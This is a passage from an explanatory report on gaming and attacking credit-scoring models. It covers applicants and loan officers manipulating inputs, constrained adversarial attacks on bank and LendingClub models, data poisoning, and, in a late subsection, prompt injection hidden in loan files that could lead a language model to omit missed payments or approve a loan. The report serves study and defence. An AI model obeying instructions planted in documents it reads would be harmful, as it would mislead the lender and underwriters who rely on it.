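The charter would also change who can limit that model. Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reports that the new bank would become the "primary originator", replacing the partner banks that now formally make the loans and set their own limits on them. If those partners only buy loans, they can still refuse ones they consider too risky, but only after Upstart's bank has decided who gets the money.

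## How do borrowers and loan sellers learn to game a model?

Applicants and loan sellers sometimes change what they do to get a lending model to approve a loan. When they succeed, the model's predictions go wrong even when the economy is stable.

### Improvement, gaming and fraud

Suppose the invented scorecard lowers *z* by 0.5 for applicants with less than $5,000 of card debt. A woman with a missed payment and $6,000 of debt has a predicted default rate of 10%, which would fall to 6.3% if she got below the limit. She could pay down the debt over several months, which would make her a better risk because she would have smaller bills to meet. She could also ask her brother to pay off part of the card and owe him the money instead. That is gaming, which means changing one's behaviour or reported data to get a better decision without becoming a better risk. Or she could enter a false figure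 on the form, which is fraud.

The scorecard produces 6.3% in every case because it has only the debt figure to work from. People can't always tell the cases apart either. If the form asks about debts to relatives and she leaves out what she owes her brother, her gaming becomes fraud. Gaming can also turn into improvement, as when someone saves money to raise a score and ends up with real savings. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey from Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for larger loans.

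A lender's own rule gives borrowers a reason to game it, and their gaming causes concept drift, a change in how the data relates to the risk of default. Suppose 100 people who really owe less than $5,000 default at a rate of 6.3%, and 50 who only appear to, because they moved their debts, default at 10%. The default rate for the whole group is then 7.5%. A retrained scorecard will give fewer points for low debt, even to people who paid theirs off.

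### A lender that thinks one step ahead

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming with the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who know the rule can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The paper models the problem as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant", who in lending are the lender and the applicant:

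1. The lender publishes a rule for approving loans.
2. The applicant may change her record from *x* to *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. The lender applies the rule to *y*, but wants the decision that would be right for *x*.

Approval is worth 1 to the applicant and refusal −1, so she will change her record if doing so gets her approved and costs less than 2. The lender knows this, so it should choose the rule that works best after applicants respond to it, even if another rule fits past data better.

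Suppose borrowers are safe if they owe less than $5,000, and applicants will hide debt to get a loan only if they have to hide less than $1,000. If the lender approves people who report at most $5,000, everyone who owes less than $6,000 will get a loan. If it lowers the limit to $4,000, only people who owe less than $5,000 will get one, which is what the lender wants. But a safe applicant who owes $4,500 now has to hide $500 to be approved. As Björkegren and colleagues point out, a firm may be satisfied with a rule that makes everyone waste effort on gaming, even though society would be better off without it.

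The stricter limit works only because hiding debt is equally hard for everyone. If half the applicants have relatives who can take over any amount of their debt and the other half have no such relatives, no limit on reported debt separates safe borrowers from risky ones.

Computing the best rule becomes impractical when there are many features and the costs of changing them are arbitrary. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can find even a local optimum. The problem is manageable for some simpler costs, such as when the cost of a change depends only on the value of the old and new records, as with the price of extra books.

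### Why cheap signals move most

A lender can work out the response to a simple rule by hand. Suppose each unit of some feature adds *b* to an applicant's score, measured by what it is worth to her, and a change of *d* units costs her ½*cd*². The first unit is then cheap and each further one costs more. Her net gain is

*bd* − ½*cd*²

When a borrower has already changed a feature by *d* units, one more unit brings her *b* and costs her about *cd*, where *c* is how much the cost of each further unit rises. She stops when the two are equal, at *d* = *b*/*c*. If two features both add $1 per unit, and *c* is $0.10 for the first and $2 for the second, she changes the first by ten units and the second by half a unit.

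If *c* is the same for everyone, this does little harm to the predictions. All applicants raise the feature by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, and the lender can subtract the increase. The trouble starts when some people can game more easily than others, because the lender can no longer tell a good gamer from a good borrower. (If good borrowers happen to be the better gamers, gaming can even improve the predictions.)

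Retraining on the gamed data may not help. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of the 2020 paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule with three features, where the most informative feature was also the easiest to game. The standard rule's average squared error was 0.25 on its training data but rose to about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Retraining removed nearly all the weight from the gamed feature, but people then gamed the other two, and the error was still about 1,500. The next retraining restored the most informative feature's original weight, and the rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. A rule designed to anticipate gaming had an error of 6.9. The economists picked an extreme case, so the sizes of these errors mean little. But each retrained rule looked accurate on its own training data, so a lender that tested it only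 on those data would not have seen the problem.

### What gaming costs in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment in which real people had tried to game a rule of this kind, so they ran one in Kenya. Digital lenders there use applicants' phone behavior to decide whether to give them small loans, and 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, though not the content of calls or messages. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash rewards instead.

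To measure *c*, the researchers first recorded what participants did in weeks when the payment did not depend on their behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a random amount for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The more people changed a behaviour for a given amount, the lower its *c*. When participants joined, they had discussed ways to change each behaviour, which was meant to imitate what borrowers would eventually learn from one another.

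Texts were much easier to change than calls. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate that the difficulty *c* is more than twice as high for receiving a call as for making one, presumably because someone else has to ring. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th, so if a given reward led the less able person to send ten extra texts, it would lead the more able one to send 25.

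The economists then built two rules that predicted a participant's income from at most three features. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The robust rule also accounted for how much people would change each behaviour. The table shows both rules from the 2020 version and the change that *b*/*c* implies for a participant with baseline gaming ability. The weights are in US cents per weekly call or text.

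| Behaviour | *c* | Standard weight | Implied change | Robust weight | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | 0.625 | +1.1 | 0.542 | +0.9 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | 0.065 | +1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | −2.1 |

The standard rule paid more for making one extra call than for sending one fewer text, but the formula implies that the number of texts would change about ten times as much as the number of calls. The robust rule kept most of the standard rule's weight on calls and removed almost three-quarters of its weight on texts sent.

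### What happened when people knew the rule

In the last phase, the app promised participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use looked like that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The app told some participants only this. It also showed others the formula in plain language and let them move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn them. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) when the average reward was about $3.

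| Predicted trait | Formula | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Hidden | $3.24 | $3.23 |
| Income | Disclosed | $3.87 | $3.66 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity | Hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity | Disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23% across all three traits. In the 2025 version, the increase is only 9.3% if the lender discloses the robust rule instead. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%. The robust rule also did no worse than the standard one when both were hidden, so a lender can use it to limit the harm from a leak without losing accuracy if no leak occurs.

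These percentages may not apply to credit. The model's three phone-use features explained only about 2% of the differences in income between people and less than 1% of the differences in intelligence. They explained about 62% of the differences in phone activity, but that trait is itself computed from phone use. The results for disclosed formulas come from only 468 weekly observations across both rules. Participants also had nothing to repay, so the experiment measured how far people will go for a reward but not whether those who game a model default more often.

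The individual changes in behaviour were also hard to measure. Participants who saw a formula for income sent about 16 fewer texts and made 12 more calls, but both estimates are so imprecise that the true change could have been zero. For the standard rule, *b*/*c* implies 11 fewer texts, which is reasonably close, but only one more call.

A lender might be able to design a robust rule without repeating this expensive experiment. The economists also asked people hypothetical questions about changing their phone use and built a rule from the answers. According to their model, this rule would achieve about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement in predicting income when people are told the rule, but none of the improvement in predicting intelligence.

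### Loan officers who tried again

Loan officers can use a model every day, so they have more chances to test it than borrowers usually get. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Officers entered each customer's data, and software produced a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The software rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change an entry and request a new rating.

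The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but one risk-management system stored them all, so the researchers could follow every change. Officers generally did not know this. On 4 May 2009 an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, one class short of the cut-off. The officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which made no difference, and then reduced the recorded debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. Half a minute later the officer changed the debts to €19,000, and the software rejected the loan again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan, 13 minutes after the first attempt.

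Officers had an incentive to do this because their bonus, worth up to 25% of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. Like the subprime lenders who sold their mortgages, they did not bear the losses. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left officers' sales targets unchanged.

After the cut-off changed so that a first rating of 12 no longer passed, the average number of attempts for applications with that first rating rose from 1.93 to 2.76. The average for applications with a first rating of 10 stayed at 1.82. Over the whole period, about 16% of the applications that failed at the first attempt had passed by the last.

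To test whether officers were just correcting mistakes, Berg and colleagues looked at how the loans performed. In the last acceptable class after the change, 10.1% of loans with more than two attempts defaulted within 12 months, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. Under the old cut-off, the figures for the last acceptable class were 12.2% and 7.1%. There was no such gap two classes inside the new cut-off, where officers had no need to alter anything. Defaults were also more common when the attempts followed each other quickly, and when officers had lowered the debts or costs they recorded for a customer. Officers need a document to record a higher income, but they can understate a customer's debts by leaving one out.

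Honest officers could produce some of this pattern too. An officer who rechecks a file only when the software rejects it will find errors that hurt the customer but miss those that help her, which would also get weak borrowers approved. Honest corrections can't explain debts that go from €10,000 to €19,000 and back within two minutes, but the default rates alone are not enough to tell how many officers lied.

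In the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that loan officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They found that many officers manipulated, and that low performers did so more towards the end of the year.

A lender's experiment with pay supports the link to incentives, although it did not involve a rule that officers could not override. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) report that when the lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume, the officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. A broker who earns a commission on each loan has much the same incentive.

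The officers still had influence after losing their discretion, because they controlled the inputs. The bank checked documents only afterwards, for a random sample of loans. It could have limited the number of attempts, required a document for every reduction in debt, or made part of the bonus depend on repayment. The best evidence of manipulation was in the bank's own log of attempts, which its risk managers had rarely used.

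### Should lenders keep the rule secret?

Hiding the formula hindered gaming in Nairobi. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to send more texts, although the formula rewarded sending fewer. This estimate is also imprecise. If a lender relies on signals that are easy to change, secrecy protects its predictions until the formula becomes known.

Secrecy may not last long. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months. He worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The officer with the €4,000 loan did not need the formula, because the software showed after each attempt whether the change had been enough. Anyone who can make enough attempts can learn a hidden rule, so a lender that depends on secrecy also has to limit and monitor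 attempts.

Secrecy also keeps honest applicants from learning why they were refused. If a woman is refused because her file shows €23,000 of debt, she won't know to contest the figure if it is wrong, or to pay the debt down if it is right. Disclosure encourages improvement as well as gaming. The robust rule from Kenya leaves out this benefit because its model assumes that changing a behaviour never changes the trait it predicts. A lender that applied the rule mechanically to credit could end up giving less weight to paying down debt just because many people respond to that incentive. The lender would first have to decide which signals it wants people to improve.

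The experiment also compared only two extremes, a hidden formula and a fully disclosed one with a calculator. Most explanations, like the notice Affirm emails to customers it turns down, fall somewhere between. Telling an applicant that her debts are too high reveals much less than giving her the exact weight on every feature, so partial disclosure should do less damage than full disclosure, but the experiment did not measure how much less. Its formula had only three features, so it also does not show what would happen with Upstart's 2,500 variables, which no applicant could follow even if she had the list.

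Before disclosing its rule, a lender can estimate how much disclosure will increase the model's error, using only people's normal behaviour and how hard it is for them to game the rule. In the 2020 version, the estimated increase for all three traits was at most 15 cents, but the measured increase was 31 cents. A lender should therefore leave a wide margin above its estimate, or disclose the rule in stages and watch which inputs start to change.

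Competition may make it hard for a lender to keep a robust rule. When a rule gives texts little weight, few people bother to game them, so the texts become informative again and routine retraining will tend to raise their weight. The lender has to keep the weight low even though its latest data support raising it. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik contrast a designer who can commit to doing this, such as a search engine, with competitive markets that use credit scores, where accuracy might improve only if the government intervened or the lenders colluded.

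## Can an attacker flip a credit decision by altering the data?

Most of the gaming in Nairobi and at the European bank exploited signals that a model had good reason to use, such as low debt. An attacker can also search for records that the model scores as safe for no good reason. Computer scientists call such a record an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives the wrong answer.

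The idea comes from image recognition. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, describe a well-known case in which slight changes to the pixels of a panda picture made a classifier label it a gibbon with very high confidence, although a person would still see a panda.

### How a loan file differs from a picture

The fields of a loan file depend on one another, unlike the pixels of an image, which an attacker can change independently. Suppose a woman earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 of it towards her debts, so her debt ratio is 30%. An attack designed for images might lower the ratio to 25% and leave the other two figures alone. The three figures would then be inconsistent, and software that repeats the division would catch the error. Other fields take only certain values, such as a risk level from 1 to 10. She can't change the lender's own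 records of her past loans, and if she misstates her income, the lender may check it against her bank statements.

Let *x* be her true record, *x*′ the altered one and *f* the model's decision. The attack looks for the *x*′ closest to *x* such that

*f*(*x*) = refuse, but *f*(*x*′) = approve

The altered record must also satisfy every constraint between fields, and match *x* in the fields she can't change.

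A change to a loan file may reflect a real improvement in the borrower's finances, such as repaid debt, whereas altering the pixels in a photo of a panda doesn't change which animal it shows. An altered loan file is an adversarial example only if the borrower's true chance of repaying has not improved enough to justify the new decision. Researchers usually have to assume this, because nobody makes a loan based on the altered file and records whether it is repaid.

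### A test on a bank's own system

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on the software that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, used to decide on overdrafts. The software, a random forest of 500 trees with 46 features, had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. It approved requests that looked safe and sent the others to an employee, who could overrule it. An attack that turned a rejection into an approval therefore also kept the employee from reviewing the request.

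The researchers first tried three standard attacks. One was designed for decision trees. The other two, PGD and CW2, work only on models such as neural networks, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked that. They then wrote their own search method, which changed only the 16 features they considered open to manipulation. It tried many versions of each request and kept those that came closest to being both possible and approved.

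| Attack | Changed the decision | Changed it with a possible request |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree attack | 74.9% | 0% |
| PGD | 17.3% | 0% |
| CW2 | 80.0% | 0% |
| Constrained search | 27.1% | 17.2% |

The standard attacks started from all requests that the model had classified correctly, while the constrained search started from 4,000 requests that it had correctly rejected. A version of the tree attack that tried to respect the constraints also produced nothing usable.

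The researchers counted the search as fully successful only if the approved overdraft exceeded 1,000 currency units. The search met this standard for 8.45% of the requests. Some requests had many successful versions, more than 13,000 in total. When the search succeeded, the overdraft usually rose to the system's maximum.

This attacker had advantages that a customer lacks. It could see the model's predicted probability for every version it tried, up to 400,000 per request (40 in each of 10,000 rounds). Its changes were also larger than those of the two neural-network attacks. Their average distance from the original was about 0.9, compared with 0.10 for PGD and 0.37 for CW2. The bank kept its features secret, so outsiders can't judge how hard it would be to change all 16 in practice. However, a longer search might have found more successful changes.

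Ghamizi and colleagues also mention that a check of the bank's historical data "revealed remarkable results for the last year". They don't explain the remark, and it is not evidence that anyone attacked the bank.

As a defence, the researchers retrained the forest on 4,000 altered requests that had flipped its decision, each labelled with the correct one. This method is called adversarial training. When they ran the search again on 4,000 new requests, it never succeeded. But they tested the retrained forest only against the attack it had been trained on. Since that attack pushed amounts to the maximum, the forest may have learned mainly to reject very large overdrafts. The paper also doesn't show how many honest customers the retrained forest would reject.

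Cartella and colleagues' work on fraud detection suggests that an attack can be much less effective against a real system than in the laboratory. They assumed that the attacker had the training data and could build a stand-in for the real model. Their altered transactions all fooled the laboratory model, but only 13.6% got past a system in commercial use. Because fraud checks often include a human investigator, the researchers also designed the attack to avoid the fields that investigators check most, which cut the number of changes to those fields by up to 64%.

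### How do current models cope?

In *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the grades that LendingClub gave its borrowers. Changing each feature by an average of 1.3% made the network misgrade 95% of applications. However, the attack could alter all 44 numerical features, including the FICO score, which applicants don't fill in themselves.

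Later tests used stricter rules. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared five kinds of neural network on 1.2 million LendingClub loans, using 28 features and nine constraints on how those features relate. The attack combined a gradient method, which uses the model's own formulas to find the most damaging change, with a search developed from the one in the bank test. The table shows each network's accuracy before and after adversarial training.

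| Network | No attack, before | Attack, before | No attack, after | Attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A lender that compared these networks only on ordinary loans would have found them almost equal and had no reason to pick STG, the only one that withstood the attack without special training. Adversarial training rescued TabTransformer and RLN but ruined STG and TabNet. (TabNet's zero without an attack suggests that accuracy here means the share of bad loans the network catches, since a network that approves everyone would catch none.)

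In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on a newer kind of model. A tabular foundation model learns in advance from artificial tables. A lender then shows it up to 10,000 past loans as examples, and it scores new applicants without further training. Under attack, TabPFNv2 caught only 8.5% of the target loans and TabICL only 10.2%. In one case, replacing some of the examples with altered but correctly labelled ones raised the share caught from 9.9% to 41.2%.

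Djilani and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model and its examples, so these are worst cases. STG's accuracy under attack after adversarial training is 81.5% in their paper but 12.1% in *TabularBench*. The gap is hard to explain because the 2025 study reused models from the earlier one, and three of the researchers worked on both or work at the same university. A lender should repeat the test on its own model before trusting a published figure for adversarial training.

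Attacks that the researchers developed on these foundation models also fooled random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Because a foundation model needs little data, an outsider could use one as a stand-in for a lender's model and develop attacks on it without access to the lender's millions of loans.

### Changing only what an applicant might change

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) limited their attacks further in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. Their gradient attacks on about 396,000 LendingClub loans could alter only income, the debt-to-income ratio, the card balance, and the share of the credit limit in use. The table shows the share of defaulters each model caught.

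| Model | No attack | Fixed-size attack (PGD) | Attack that seeks the nearest flip (DeepFool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.7% | 75.1% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% |

Under the fixed-size attack, the logistic regression would approve 350 out of 1,000 defaulters instead of 242. This damage is serious but far smaller than the collapse in *TabularBench*. The fixed-size attack affected simple and complex models to a similar degree.

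The changes were not always small. The fixed-size attack could move each field by a tenth of its range in the data, so if incomes ran from zero to $250,000, an applicant could overstate hers by $25,000. Lenders usually get card balances from a credit bureau, so to change them an applicant would have to move real debt.

The models' AUC without an attack was also oddly high, at about 90%, compared with 60% to 70% in the other LendingClub studies in the previous sections. This version of the data may contain a field that reveals who defaulted, so the size of the drops may not carry over to a real lender. Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another online lender. The models ranked those borrowers much less accurately, but the comparison between defences came out the same way.

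After adversarial training, the transformer reached an AUC of 98% on attacked data, which seems too good because it is higher than on honest data. The share of good borrowers approved did not change at all under attack, so the attack must have altered only the records of people who later defaulted. The model could therefore identify defaulters by recognising the fixed-size shift in their data, and the researchers acknowledge that it partly does this. Real applicants who are good risks also overstate their incomes, so a lender could not rely on this clue.

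Training on PGD also did not protect the transformer against a different kind of attack. When the researchers set random fields to extreme values, the model's AUC was 86.1% after PGD training, compared with 86.4% without adversarial training. Training on a mixture of attacks gave an AUC of 87.5% and raised the share of defaulters caught under DeepFool from 50.5% to 75.6%. A mixture is the more sensible choice for a lender that doesn't know what attackers will try, but it covers only the attacks included in it.

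### Rewording a loan description

Some online lenders ask borrowers to describe why they want the money, and a model can use this text as well as numerical data. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, tested transformers on such descriptions from peer-to-peer lending, where investors fund other people's loans. Small changes to a description could substantially alter the model's output even when the meaning stayed the same.

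Constraint checks don't help here, because both versions are possible descriptions of the same loan. The borrower also hasn't lied. The right decision is clearer than with numerical data, since rewording a sentence doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

In the toy pricing example, suppose rewording lowers a borrower's predicted default rate from 10% to 7%. Her interest rate falls from 20% to 16.1%, and the lender earns 4.5% on average instead of 8%. Another borrower with the same true risk may happen to choose a phrase that raises her predicted default rate to 13%, so she pays 24.1% interest. She loses money even though no attacker is involved, and she has no way of knowing why.

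Schwab and Kriebel tried two remedies. Adversarial training made the model more robust without reducing its predictive performance. Topic modelling, which reduces a description to broad themes such as medical bills or home repairs, gave a summary of what borrowers wrote that was more stable and easier to interpret. In their economic analysis, robust models reduced mispricing and benefited both lenders and borrowers.

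Themes are harder to manipulate by swapping in a synonym, but they leave out detail. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) notes that topic models need extensive text preparation and cannot fully capture nuance and context. A topic model might label the explanation from Affirm's late-paying borrower "late payment" and omit the old address that excuses her.

### Forged documents and invented borrowers

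A forged payslip can lead to a wrong credit decision even when the model works as intended. If the payslip shows an income of $6,000 a month instead of $3,000, the model may give the right score for someone who earns $6,000. A more robust model would make the same mistake, because the error is in the document. AI tools that generate images and text could make convincing forgeries cheaper and let one person submit many different ones, although how much they have added to lenders' losses is a separate question.

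Checking documents is worthwhile only if forgery is common enough. In the earlier break-even example, a default costs the lender 650. If a check costs 5 per loan and catches every forgery that would have led to default, it pays for itself once more than about 0.8% of loans involve such forgeries. If it catches only half of them, the threshold rises to 1.5%.

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details into a borrower who does not exist. A fraudster can build a modest record of loans and repayments in this person's name, then borrow a large amount and disappear. Until then, the record may look like that of an honest young borrower with a short credit history. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards, whom Björkegren and colleagues describe, did something similar on a smaller scale if the lender saw each card as a separate customer. His $30,000 is a recorded loss, unlike the simulated losses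 in the experiments on altered data.

Invented borrowers can also raise the interest rates that honest applicants pay. Suppose 1,000 honest applicants with short credit histories default at a rate of 6%, and 20 synthetic identities join the group and all default. If the lender records these cases as ordinary defaults, the group's default rate rises to 7.8%. In the toy pricing example, the next honest applicant then pays 17.2% interest instead of 14.9%. A lender can avoid this only if it recognises the fraud and keeps those cases out of the training data, which is hard when there is no victim to report it.

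### Corrupting what the model learns from

The synthetic identities in this example corrupt the training data by accident. Doing this deliberately is called data poisoning. The attacker makes the model learn a false rule in advance, instead of altering the application he wants the lender to approve.

The more genuine data a lender has, the more false data an attacker needs. If a group of 50 past borrowers has a default rate of 20%, adding 50 false records of repaid loans halves it. For a group of 5,000, the attacker would need 5,000 false records. Broad patterns in a large lender's data are therefore much harder to corrupt than rare ones. Label delay also gives some protection, since a false borrower must make months of payments before the lender records the loan as repaid.

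Frequent retraining could weaken both protections. A model trained only on recent loans has less genuine data to outweigh the false records, and it is trained on them sooner. When banks share a model, such as Upstart's, false records at one bank could affect the others. These are inferences from how the systems work, not reports of attacks.

The closest laboratory evidence concerns models that learn from examples given at the time of use. Djilani and colleagues describe earlier research in which changing a single example could force a very simple transformer to make any prediction the attacker chose. That attack did not readily work on larger models, but gradient methods worked. Djilani and colleagues' own loan experiments assumed clean examples, so they don't show how easily an attacker could poison a lender's foundation model.

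### Instructions hidden in a file

A language model receives both the lender's instructions and the document as text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction from the lender. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The injected sentence may be invisible to a person who opens the file.

The damage depends on what the lender lets the language model do. If the model only copies the monthly income from a payslip, the worst result is a false figure, which a bank statement could expose like any other forgery. If it summarises the file for an underwriter, it could leave out two missed payments, and the underwriter would have no reason to look for them. If it makes the decision itself, a single sentence added by the attacker could get the loan approved.

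It is still conjecture that an attacker could flip a lender's decision by putting instructions to the model in the data. The experiments on LendingClub data altered numbers and categories. Schwab and Kriebel's experiment is closer, because it shows that text from a borrower can mislead a credit model, but it reworded descriptions and did not give the model instructions.

### Which defences hold up?

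Independent verification works against the widest range of attacks, because a lender that gets an income figure from an employer or a bank does not have to rely on the applicant's figure. It also limits the damage that unverified data can do. In the invented scorecard, five years in the same job lowers *z* by 0.5. Suppose the lender verifies everything except job tenure and approves applicants up to the break-even default rate of 13.3%. A false claim about tenure can then get approval for applicants whose true default rate is as high as 20.2%, and the expected loss on such a loan is at most about 52.

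With a scorecard, a lender can calculate this limit by hand and verify employment only where it would change the decision. With a neural network or hundreds of decision trees, the lender has to search for the worst case and may miss it. Verifying employment slows down the decision and can exclude honest people who are paid in cash or whose employers keep poor records.

Checks for impossible combinations are easy to run, and at the Luxembourg bank they would have stopped all three standard attacks. But they would have missed every valid request that the constrained search produced, and they can't detect a forged payslip whose figures add up. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend combining such checks with outside verification and adversarial training, but tested only the adversarial training.

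Adversarial training is a useful extra layer of defence. It can fix a weakness that the lender has found, sometimes with little loss of accuracy, but the STG and TabNet results show that it can also ruin a model. A convincing test would let the attacker adapt to the new defence. *Designing an attack-defense game* (2023) applies this idea to models of bank transactions in a competition between attackers and defenders.

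Limiting the number of attempts would have hindered the search at the Luxembourg bank most directly. Even its quickest successes took around 200 rounds, or up to 8,000 scored versions of one request. A limit of ten attempts per customer would make such a search impossible, unless the attacker could practise on a substitute model or had many identities (30 SIM cards, for example, would allow 300 attempts).

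A lender that prices loans by risk also reveals more with each attempt than one that only approves or rejects. In the toy pricing example, anyone who knows the target return of 8% can work out from an offer of 13.7% that the predicted default rate is 5%. An applicant can then see whether a change to her application brought her closer to approval or a lower price, much as the search at the Luxembourg bank did. The lender could reveal less by quoting rates in steps of several percentage points, but then some borrowers would pay too much for their risk and others too little.

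## Do human reviewers correct the model's mistakes?

At the Luxembourg bank, an employee reviewed each overdraft request that the software did not approve and could overrule the software. Many lenders rely on such reviewers to catch errors that better data and sturdier models have not prevented. Upstart's former chief executive, by contrast, said his company does not overrule its model. Lending experiments suggest that reviewers can improve on a good model, but mainly when they know something about the borrower that is missing from the model's data.

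### What a useful override needs

An override is a person's decision to depart from the model's recommendation on a particular loan. It usually helps only if the reviewer has information that the model lacks. The toy lender gave up an expected profit of 40 whenever it refused someone whose default rate was 8%, not the predicted 15%. A reviewer could recover that profit if she learned, for instance, that the applicant had missed a payment only because the bill went to an old address. If that explanation is false, approving the loan loses money on average.

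The reviewer needs time to find this out. If an interview costs 20, as in the subprime example, interviewing refused applicants pays only if at least half of them are 8% risks. Interviews are even harder to justify for small loans. Loan officers at one Chinese company spend about half an hour with each applicant. At that pace, Affirm, which handles 255 transactions a minute, would need 7,650 reviewers at work at all times to review every transaction.

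She also needs the authority to act on what she learns. Front-desk staff at many German banks cannot change a red or green result. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, a case study of German consumer lending, warn against putting people into an automated process just so that someone is liable for its decisions. (Officers at the European bank, who could not override a rejection, changed the data instead.)

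Feedback is the hardest condition to meet because a reviewer may wait a year to learn whether an approval was right, and she never learns whether a refusal was. The only mistakes she sees are bad approvals, which could make her too strict.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject recommendations that are better than their own judgement.

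Suppose a model makes the right decision on 900 of 1,000 applications. A reviewer who accepts every decision also gets 900 right. If she overrides the model 50 times and is right in 40 of those cases, she gets 930. If she overrides it 200 times and is right in 60, she corrects more of its mistakes but adds 140 of her own, and gets 820. Of these three cases, she does best when she agrees with the model on 95% of applications, so a low override rate does not by itself show automation bias.

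A better model can make people less careful. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people gain less from staying attentive when the AI is more accurate, so a very good algorithm may lead to worse joint decisions than a weaker one. His experiment involved 181 recruiters reading CVs, so loan officers may behave differently. Züger and colleagues point out that people can lose skills when they work with automated systems, which makes them worse at supervising those systems.

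In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Joint decisions were better than either the evaluators' or the algorithm's alone, though the size of the gain varied by condition.

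The gain came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, Lu explained in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview published by Arizona State University's ASU News. Evaluators did best when they disagreed because the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other, for example if it listed a spotless repayment record as a key factor but still recommended refusal. Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made their overrides more accurate. They wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

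According to the article's introduction, loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations. But the experiment varied what evaluators could see, not how much encouragement they received, so its results are no reason for a lender to tell its staff to disagree more. Lu said that excessive disagreement made decisions worse.

How a lender displays a recommendation also matters. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, and paid them a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's exact score. Three more groups saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group.

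Reviewers who saw only whether the score was above 50% were right four percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score, and six points more often than those without AI. Having less information may have helped because a reviewer who sees a score of 55% might distrust it and refuse the loan, even though approval is more likely to be right. If she sees only that the score is above 50%, she can't tell this applicant from one with 95%, so she is more likely to approve the loan.

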